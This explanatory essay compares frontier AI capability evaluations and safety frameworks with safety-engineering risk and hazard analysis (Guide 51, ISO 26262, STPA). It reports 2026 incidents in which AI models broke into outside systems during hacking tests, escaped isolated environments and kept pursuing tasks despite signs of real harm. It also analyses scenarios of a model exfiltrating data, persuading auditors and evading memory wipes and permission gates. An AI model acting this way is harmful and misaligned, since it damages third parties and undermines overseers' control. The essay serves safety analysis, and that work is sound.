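# Capability Evaluations and Risk Assessment for Frontier AI

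## What capability evaluations and risk assessments are

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in some domain, such as biology, hacking or AI research. A risk assessment is broader and involves identifying how a system could lead to harm, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and comparing the result with an agreed level of acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) run capability evaluations before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Safety engineers, whose methods come from work on nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons, dispute that this amounts to assessing the risk.

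### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers set out their procedure in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of the conditional promise at the core of these frameworks: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer holds back deployment or development until they are. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of success, which would let many more people make such weapons. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fails to get this advice from the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up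 the trained model, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

The logic dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers carry out risk assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities" and decide how to deploy a model based on the assessed risk. The if-then version came from METR, a testing organisation then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what such a policy should settle: which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections would contain them, how the developer tests for them, whether it is prepared to pause if the protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check. Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI followed in December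 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Another 13 companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul that May. The frameworks have since been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

One of METR's reasons for the if-then design was that people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought it too early to worry could both support the same rule, since it would stop development only if dangerous capabilities appeared. METR added the condition that the evaluations be "sufficiently accurate". The scheme was therefore built to work without an agreed estimate of the risk, and its critics now object in large part to the lack of one.

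OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or have no feasible remedy. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which call for stronger safeguards or a halt. For cybersecurity at the Critical level, the threat is that a single actor could use the model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical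 systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

That row of the policy came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model in development, and was pausing internal work on it that fell short of stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one type of training. The company attributed the pause to the Astra finding and to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another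 company, Hugging Face. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) described the response: training to refuse harmful requests more reliably, monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and restricted access to the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The pauses covered parts of the work, and smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. Tests had established what Astra could do, but the last step, releasing it, also required a judgement about risk that a capability score does not provide. OpenAI had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

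### The main kinds of test

Before testing, developers and outside specialists write threat scenarios, which describe how a danger might come about, and choose tests to fit them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes this practice. The tests fall into roughly four kinds.

- **Question sets:** the model answers fixed questions, for instance on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computing.
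- **Agent tasks:** the model gets tools and a goal, such as writing a working attack on a known software flaw.
- **Expert red-teaming:** specialists probe the model by hand to find the most dangerous thing they can get it to do.
- **Human uplift trials:** some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their performance is the uplift.

Methods further down this list cost more and, broadly, give stronger evidence. Nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model helps novices with biological weapons. As the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, experimenters would give reasonably talented people without relevant training some basic equipment and the model, instruct them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group who had everything except the model. Real trials replace the weapon with a harmless stand-in,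 such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans but is about as hard to handle. In another variant, a human expert replaces the model and plays the part of a future AI over chat. The transcripts show which steps novices most need help with, and testers can then put the novices' questions to a model.

Question sets were the most common test when that primer appeared, and they can help rule out a dangerous capability but not establish one. Testers pick a task that is strictly easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails the easier task, it very probably cannot do the harder one, and the developer can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A pass is only weak evidence of danger, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than coaching somebody through growing it, and the model may also have met the answers in its training data. OpenAI worried about such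 contamination when Astra scored 100% on a published test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

Failing a test can also mislead, because a model that does badly with one prompt may do well with another, or with further training or better tools. Testers therefore have to try hard to bring out the model's best performance. Some developers also act while a model still seems slightly below the threshold, which leaves a margin for anything the tests missed.

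This works well for weak models but less well for strong ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The first condition depends on ruling out that the model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

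### The five stages of risk management

Risk management is an older discipline than capability evaluation, with standards for medical devices, industrial plant and organisations in general. Safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws five stages of risk management from these standards, and capability tests are much more useful for some stages than for others.

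In the first step, *planning*, the organisation describes the system, its intended use and its setting, and defines its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. Testing the model cannot determine the acceptable level of risk, because that depends on what society will tolerate, such as how many deaths per year.

*Identification* is the search for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences of those events, and the controls already in place. A surprising test result can add to the list, but testers usually choose what to test from threats that somebody has already thought of, so a path to harm that nobody has imagined will have no test.

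In the *analysis* stage, the assessor gathers the information needed to determine how likely and how bad the consequences are. Capability tests are most useful in this stage. For example, an uplift trial might show that novices with a model complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices without one, which is directly relevant to likelihood. To estimate the risk, the assessor also needs information that capability tests can't provide: how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials, how often the safeguards or the police would stop them, and how many people an attack would kill.

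In risk management, *evaluation* means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria set during planning and deciding whether to accept that risk. The term can be confusing because AI developers also use it for their tests. Test results inform this decision only through the risk analysis, and the comparison can't be made if nobody set criteria.

*Mitigation* reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Testing is useful again here, because the developer can attack its own safeguards and count the failures. On OpenAI's set of prompts meant to bypass Astra's restrictions on hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The harm from the remaining 8.5% again depends on who is asking and what the other safeguards block.

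ISO 31000, the general international standard, uses "risk assessment" to cover the middle three stages together: identification, analysis and evaluation. Writers on AI governance often use the term more narrowly. Alaga and colleagues divide frontier safety frameworks into four components and use "risk assessment" for the one that gathers evidence about a system's capabilities. They add that developers could widen this component to cover the world outside the model, with thresholds that combine likelihood and severity. Some, but not all, of the disagreement between engineers and developers comes from these two uses of the term.

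### The objection and the reply

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, make the engineers' case most sharply. They are concerned with AI in the armed forces and critical infrastructure, but their criticism also applies to the frameworks themselves. In terms of the stages above, they make four claims.

1. **No hazard analysis.** Capability tests have taken the place of the systematic search for the ways a system, in a given use and setting, can lead to harm.
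2. **No estimate of severity, exposure and likelihood.** A test result does not show how bad the harm would be, how many people or assets it could reach, or how probable it is.
3. **No stated acceptable risk.** Developers do not declare beforehand how much risk is tolerable, and nobody with a public mandate has done it for them.
4. **No traceable thresholds.** An outsider cannot follow a capability threshold back, step by step, to an accepted level of risk and the assumptions behind it.

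Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue the first, third and fourth claims directly. They complain that "red-teaming" has displaced established techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They also argue that the frameworks "fail to justify their safety targets". The second claim follows from their comparison with industrial safety, where a protective function at the strictest of four standard levels may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Developers instead state aims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when someone adapts systematic safety thinking to them. Ziosi and colleagues, a large group from universities, standards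 bodies and policy institutes, make the milder claim that emerging practice is "often misaligned" with established risk management and may undermine it.

Developers reply that capability is their best proxy for risk, because they can measure it before release and a model that cannot do a dangerous task adds little to the danger. They think a numerical estimate of the risk would rest on guesses about events that have never happened, and so would be a worse guide than the tests.

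Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will track an area only if it can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Some governance researchers take a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends if-then commitments partly because people can adopt them without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. Developers' practice has also shifted in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February to require Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

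## Capability, hazard, exposure and harm

Safety engineers and AI developers disagree in part about whether a dangerous ability counts as a hazard. Engineers build a risk assessment on a list of hazards, and they give "hazard" and related terms fixed meanings. A model that can plan a cyberattack fits some of those meanings well and others badly.

### The engineers' definitions

The most general definitions are in ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014). Two international standards bodies wrote it for people who draft safety standards. *Harm* means that people are hurt or their health suffers, or that there is "damage to property or the environment". A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm". A *hazardous event* is an "event that can cause harm", and a *hazardous situation* is one in which people, property or the environment face at least one hazard. The guide divides the probability of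 harm, one of the two parts of risk, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

ISO/IEC did not define exposure itself, so the usual source is ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) quotes its definition of *exposure* as the "state of being in an operational situation that can be hazardous" if it coincides with the failure that the engineers are studying. An operational situation is anything that can happen in a vehicle's life, such as driving, parking or maintenance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines *controllability* as the "ability to avoid a specified harm or damage" through "timely reactions of the persons involved", who can be the driver, the passengers or people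 nearby. Carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and the ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

Putze and colleagues illustrate these terms with an automated car following a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. Nothing in the car has broken, but its sensors can't properly detect the truck's load, so the car does not adjust its distance, and that distance is the hazard. The hazardous event occurs when the ice slides off with the car close behind, and the harm is any injury that follows. Exposure depends on how often the car ends up behind icy trucks, and controllability depends on whether somebody can brake or swerve in time.

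ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard, limits hazards to those caused by malfunctions and limits harm to physical injury to people. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out the underlying assumption that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Neither limit suits AI models. A model that gives a criminal exactly the help requested may be working as built, and most cyberattacks damage data and businesses rather than injure people. ISO later published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards without a malfunction. But Putze and colleagues found that it relies on the term "hazardous behaviour", which neither standard defines, and they recommend returning to the broad definition of hazard in Guide 51. That seems right for AI too. Exposure then needs a broader definition than the one used for cars, covering how many people, assets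 or occasions a hazard can reach, and how often.

Exposure is hard to estimate even for cars. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (Czerny, Suchala and Runyon, 2014) calls it one of the more difficult parts of the rating, because an accident typically requires a failure and several situations to occur together. The car safety standard ISO 26262 includes tables of common driving situations with suggested exposure levels, though Czerny and colleagues warn that these can give a value that is too high or too low. AI developers have no such table for how often someone has a motive to cause harm, access to a laboratory and access to a chatbot at the same time.

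*Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A product that is safe in this sense still has hazards, and according to ISO/IEC, people commonly misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. Which risks are tolerable depends on society's current values, so Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, believed that engineers should not decide this alone.

### Capability, propensity and threat model

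AI researchers distinguish a model's *capability*, which is what it can do when testers try hard to get the best out of it, from its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A model that can break into a server might refuse nearly every time, or it might break in whenever it gets stuck on an assignment. A capability test in which testers tell it to break in will not distinguish between these cases.

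Capability and propensity also need different evidence. One clean success can be enough to establish a capability. A propensity is a rate measured under particular conditions, so a thousand good responses in one kind of test may reveal little about behavior in a kind that nobody tried. Guide 51 has no separate term for propensity. The failure rate of a pump or a brake is a rough equivalent, but evaluators of AI models also have to ask whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, which engineers don't usually have to ask about a brake.

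A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm with the help of an AI model, by which steps, and with what result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists in safety assurance, treats "threat model" as analogous to "hazardous event" in Guide 51. The match is loose, because a threat model describes a chain of events. In the usual threat model for biological weapons, a malicious person looks for advice, gets it from the model, obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it. Any of these steps can fail, and the model takes part in only some of them. Writing out the whole chain gives a developer the outline of a risk estimate. The developer's capability test then usually covers the steps where the model helps.

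### The argument that a capability is not a hazard

Khlaaf and Myers West, writing in April 2025, accuse AI developers of confusing the two vocabularies. In their view the developers have let "capabilities" stand in for safety risks, when capability evaluations are not "context- or safety-specific hazards or failure modes" as engineers understand them. Their argument is scattered over several pages, but it has a simple structure:

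1. Safety is relative to a use and a setting.
2. A capability score is not relative to a use or a setting.
3. Therefore a capability score cannot show that a system is safe.

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the first premise with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, not vehicles in general, because the requirements and the accepted risk depend on where the vehicle will operate. An assessment of "general" safety would have to cover every use at once, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider intractable. Other standards also tie safety to a specific use. The British defence ministry defines a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as covering "a given application" in a given operating environment, and the American standard for driverless cars adopted this definition.

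Koopman and Widen accept this but add that someone or something has to keep the system inside the setting for which the engineers judged it safe. The pilot of an ordinary aircraft does this by staying out of extreme weather. A driverless car has no pilot, so the car itself must avoid setting out in conditions it can't handle and respond safely if such conditions arise without warning. The first premise still holds, but for a system that acts on its own, a claim of safety in a setting is incomplete without a reason to believe that the system will stay there.

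The second premise is weaker. It holds for general benchmarks, since a military commander can learn very little from a model's score on puzzles about how well it would pick out targets, the sort of use Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind. But many of the tests in frontier safety frameworks have a use built into them. An uplift trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help is designed around a kind of user, task and equipment. Even a plain hacking score depends on which tools the testers supplied and whether they left the safeguards on. These scores therefore reflect some of the setting in which a model would be used, but they still leave out much of it, such as who can reach the model, how many of them would try to misuse it, and what stands in their way. Ziosi and colleagues make this more moderate criticism. They find that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility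 of harm and often neglect outside factors, including the threat landscape.

The softened premise still supports the conclusion if the conclusion is only about the score on its own, but it does not show that the score is worthless as evidence. If a model cannot do some task with any prompt or any tool, then no route to harm that requires the model to do that task is possible, whatever the setting. A capability test can therefore show something about safety, though only for those routes, and only if the testers are right that the model cannot do the task.

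The argument also does not quite establish that a capability is not a hazard. In Guide 51, the setting matters to the terms "safety" and "hazardous situation", but it is not part of the definition of "hazard". Petrol in a locked store is a hazard, although with good locks and no flames it may pose very little risk. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger case under narrower definitions like the one in ISO 26262, where a hazard has to come from the malfunction of a particular system. Which side is right about the word therefore depends on the standard used.

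Apart from their complaint about the word, they argue that developers' tests concentrate on what a model might do of its own accord and on how people might misuse it. They say this neglects the hazards that arise when a system does its intended job, which have always been the main concern of safety engineering.

### Three hard cases

If the model with the highest hacking score on record ran on a machine with no network connection, and one careful researcher read its output, its score would be the same as on the open internet, but its exposure, and so for the moment its risk, would be close to nil. This case largely supports Khlaaf and Myers West, but isolation and skill are not independent, because a model that is better at hacking may make the computer it runs on less secure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a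 previously unknown flaw, on the way to the Hugging Face break-in. A high enough score is therefore a reason to doubt the isolation.

Suppose a water company lets a small, cheap model control the pump that adds chlorine to the supply. The model would score low on every dangerous-capability test in every frontier safety framework, but it could still misread a sensor and release a dangerous dose. How bad this is depends on the chemical (severity), how many households drink the water before anyone notices (exposure), and whether an operator can shut the pump in time (controllability). More ability would probably make this model safer. Developers can fairly answer that their frameworks deal with catastrophic misuse and that the pump is the water company's responsibility. That division of labour is sensible, but it means that a low score supports only the conclusion that the model gives attackers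 little help, not that the model is safe.

A driverless taxi that stops to avoid a crash when it meets something it cannot handle may block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by the San Francisco fire department of driverless taxis interfering with its work. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, but each delay added some risk for whoever was waiting for help. A test of how well the car avoids collisions would have missed the problem, because the hazard came from a cautious manoeuvre in a place where emergency crews needed to pass.

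The last case keeps the model fixed and changes only how people access it. In one version, the developer runs the model on its own computers, screens requests, monitors for abuse and can close an account or withdraw the model. In the other, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, train the refusals away and keep a copy permanently. Publishing the weights doesn't change the model's underlying ability, but it greatly increases the number of people who can misuse it and removes most of the ways to intervene afterwards. A tester could detect the difference by scoring the whole product with its safeguards included, but that test would measure the setting as well as the model.

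### The test-environment incidents of 2026

Capability tests have themselves caused real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during hacking exercises. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident and said that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

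In each exercise, the model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the environments were open to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built them. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as testers normally do to measure what the underlying model can do.

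One fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then entered the systems of a security firm. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after concluding that its target was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

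The incidents required some capability, but not much. Anthropic described the techniques in the first three as basic. The setting mattered more. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested the filters that ship with a released model, Claude Fable 5, against the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that they would have blocked all three. So either change to the setting would have prevented the harm without altering what the models could do.

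The models' behaviour also mattered, and Anthropic came to give it more weight. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had been given false information. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence selectively in favour of carrying on and tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The evidence on Mythos 5 came from rerunning the model from points in the original transcript after altering the facts it was shown. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

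Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These rates measure propensity, but the later models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is uncertain how they would act on a real network. The original incidents don't clearly separate behaviour from ability either. The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and stopped where Mythos 5 carried on, but it continued its attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

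Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had given it access deliberately, not through a wrong connection. The UK AI Security Institute reported the case on 4 August.

In Guide 51's terms, the hacking ability of an unguarded model was a hazard, the open connection exposed outside companies to it, and each attack was a hazardous event. The harm included deleted records at one company, which can count as "damage to property" if the phrase is read broadly. Under ISO 26262, there would have been no harm because nobody was hurt. There was little chance of avoiding the damage, because the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing, although the public site's own security checks did remove the harmful software.

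The incidents support Khlaaf and Myers West's first premise better than their own examples do. Anthropic came close to stating that premise when it wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The incidents also show a gap that better capability tests alone would not have closed. Anthropic was running the exercises because it knew that its models could hack. But it said that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and had no solution within bounds.

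### When the capability is itself the hazard

For misuse by outsiders, which accounts for a large class of harms, developers have a good answer to the charge that they are testing the wrong thing. A model can enable misuse without malfunctioning or having any bad tendency of its own, because it only needs to be useful to the wrong person. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen meets that definition through its capability alone.

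The rest of Guide 51 mostly supports this reading. It tells designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Criminal use of a capable model to break into computers seems predictable enough. Terrorist use of one to make a weapon fits the definition less well, because attempts are so rare, and the guide's own examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineering has traditionally left deliberate attackers to the separate field of security. But Khlaaf and Myers West themselves describe misuse as an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and computer crime, so they can hardly object that it lies outside risk assessment.

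Some safety engineers already treat capabilities as hazards in practice. Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, but their worked example lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as one of two hazardous events. A capability is not strictly an event, so "hazard" would be a better label. Still, listing it allows them to treat it as engineers treat a toxic chemical that a plant needs. They trace the capability to material in the training data, judge that developers can't remove all of it, and use training and guardrails to reduce the risk, leaving a residual risk for somebody to accept or reject.

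Calling a capability a hazard puts it on the list at the start of a risk assessment and leaves most of the assessment still to be done. A test can then help estimate severity, since help with a more lethal agent is worse, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. It doesn't measure how many attackers would actually try, or the exposure, which for a misused model depends on how many potential attackers have access to it and how many people they could reach. Two models with the same score can differ on all of these, as the case of the released weights shows.

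The answer also covers only misuse, so it doesn't apply to the water pump, where the danger is a lack of ability. Harm from a model's own conduct requires both ability and propensity, and Mythos 5's successors suggest that propensity can change a good deal from one model to the next.

Developers can do without the missing quantities, such as the number of attackers, only when a test shows that the model lacks the ability. In that case there is no hazard for anyone to be exposed to. Capability tests got much of their value from this while models were weak.

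## How a hazard analysis would treat a frontier model

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer or deployer has to work out how that ability could cause harm in a particular setting, and what else could go wrong there. Engineers do this with a hazard analysis. The standard methods have different starting points and miss different kinds of accidents.

### Four methods

In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces an early tree for a hot water tank that bursts. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open and a fault in the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve keeps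 the heating on. The analyst uses knowledge of the system's parts to list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event. An analyst who knows how often each part fails can also calculate the event's probability. The method gives little help with finding causes. Thomas cites a tree for an aircraft collision warning that left out the possibility that the warning appears and the air traffic controller doesn't notice it.

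*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works forwards from the parts of a system. The analyst lists the components and writes down how each could fail, why, and how that would affect the whole system. For example, dirt might make a valve stick shut, which would cut off the water. In a common extension, the analyst also rates the severity and probability of each failure to produce a ranked table. Each row starts from a single failure, so the table leaves out accidents that need several failures at once and accidents in which every part works as designed.

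A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from a description of how a process should run. As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, a team takes each parameter, such as flow or temperature, and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, such as "no flow", and records them in a table with the existing controls. The starting description is hard to provide for a language model, because nobody has specified what most of its outputs should be.

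*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen without anything breaking. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, and the computer shut off the thrusters in mid-air. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure (who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back). The third step is to look for orders that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and the fourth is to work out why they might occur. This produces safety requirements that the analyst can trace back to the losses.

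A command, or *control action*, can be unsafe in four ways. It may be missing when the system needs it, cause harm when given, come at the wrong time or out of sequence, or last too long or stop too soon. Of the four methods, STPA seems to fit AI models best, because a model can do great damage even when all the hardware and software around it works as intended.

### A coding agent with access to live systems

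Suppose an online retailer lets a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, maintain its website. The agent can edit the code, run commands on the live servers, and read and change the customer database. An engineer assigns the work. An ordinary program, called a permission gate, lets routine commands through and holds the rest until the engineer approves them.

The retailer, its customers and anyone else affected first name the losses they want to avoid. The analyst then looks for hazards that could lead to those losses. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. This definition is narrower than the one in Guide 51, "potential source of harm".

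| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Customers' orders and records are gone for good | Live records are wrong or missing, and no good copy exists |
| Private information about customers gets out | Customer data can reach people with no right to it |
| Another organisation suffers damage | The retailer's servers are sending hostile commands to outside computers |

"The agent is good at hacking" doesn't belong in the second column. The handbook excludes states that a system must be in to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight, and a good coding agent has to know a lot about how software breaks. "The agent makes a mistake" doesn't belong there either, because it is a possible cause of all three hazards.

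The next step is to draw the control structure. Managers set the engineer's priorities. The engineer gives the agent tasks, approves or refuses the commands the gate has held, and can suspend the agent's access. The agent acts on the servers and the database through the gate. As feedback, the agent sees the output of its commands, and the engineer sees the agent's reports and the gate's alerts. The line from the engineer to the agent doesn't imply that the agent will comply, since the handbook distinguishes control from obedience.

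The analyst can derive a long list of unsafe control actions from this structure. One is that *the agent deletes records while it is connected to the live database*. Deleting records is dangerous only when they are live, and the agent may safely delete test data every day.

The agent might do this because it takes the live database for a test copy. Perhaps the two have similar names, the task description mentions only a test database, and the output of a delete command looks the same in both. The lander's computer acted on a similar error, and so, in part, did the Claude models that Anthropic had told they had no internet access. Alternatively, the agent might recognise the live database and delete the records anyway because that is the quickest way to finish the task. Clearer labels would help with the mistaken identity but not with the recklessness. The analyst should therefore look for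 requirements that work in both cases:

- The passwords that the agent uses for test work must not open the live database.
- The live database must refuse bulk deletions unless a recent backup exists and somebody has checked that it can be restored.

A second unsafe control action involves a person: *the engineer does not suspend the agent's access while customer records are leaving the company*. Perhaps the gate checks commands one at a time and each looks harmless, or the alert arrives at night. The engineer may have approved so many requests that they no longer read them, a kind of habituation that Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, warn about. Or the engineer may see the alert but lack the authority to stop the work the day before a big sale. Several requirements follow:

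- The gate must block transfers of customer records to unapproved addresses without waiting for the engineer.
- Somebody with the authority to suspend the agent must be on call at all hours, and alerts must reach that person within minutes.
- Suspending the agent must cancel its passwords and stop any programs it has started.

STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so probabilities would have to come from elsewhere. Capability evaluations could inform some steps more than others.

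| Step | What a capability evaluation could add | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Nothing | What people are unwilling to lose |
| Hazards | Occasionally, a surprising result that suggests a new one | A systematic list for this company |
| Control structure | Whether the agent can get around the gate | Who has authority over whom |
| Unsafe control actions | Which commands the agent can carry out | When those commands would be dangerous here |
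| Causes | How well the agent can tell a live system from a test copy | Whether the engineer reads the alerts |
| Requirements | Whether the technical barriers hold against this agent | Whether somebody is on call |

Capability tests probably matter most for checking the control structure. The analyst has drawn the agent as acting only through the gate, but a strong enough model could find a way around it. When OpenAI models escaped from their test environment, they used a route that even an accurate diagram of the intended controls would have missed. The analyst therefore needs capability tests, and can give testers a specific question to answer, such as whether this agent can get past this gate with the tools it has.

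### Published attempts

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is the most developed application of hazard analysis to a frontier model. It uses a scenario from an earlier safety case sketch, in which an AI company assigns research on its confidential code to a model it doesn't fully trust. A weaker but trusted model screens the work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a safety team can shut down the whole deployment.

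Mylius listed six possible losses for the company and focused on the loss of its intellectual property. The hazard was the model sending sensitive data to outsiders. Mylius then traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In the first, the safety team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown, because the company is rushing to finish the research and the security staff lack the authority to overrule its research leaders. In the second, the software orders the model's memory to be wiped between tasks, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks the result. In the third, the auditor approves malicious work because the model has persuaded them to trust it, which is easier if the same auditor deals with it every time. In the fourth, the model keeps notes in ordinary files, so wiping its memory achieves little.

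Mylius compared the results with the earlier safety-case sketch, which did not aim to be exhaustive. They were not compared with any capability tests, so they don't show that such tests had missed these hazards. The analysis added causes rather than new hazards, since Mylius started from a threat model that already contained 18 of the hazards. A test of the model alone would clearly miss some of these causes, such as a security team being unable to enforce a shutdown. The persuaded auditor is a less clear case, because testers can measure how persuasive a model is. The analysis gives them a reason to do so with auditors in particular.

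Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The control structure came from a published scenario, so the study can't show how well the method works inside a real AI company. Mylius recommends that a developer try it on one threat model with one or two people and compare the findings with those of its current process. In ordinary software, according to Mylius, two Google engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of service reliability and found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented.

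Analyses of smaller systems have found more specific hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model, reports emailed with known errors, and a doctored description of the target system that steers the results. All of them concern how the tool handles the model's inputs and outputs, so a model with better evaluation scores would not remove them.

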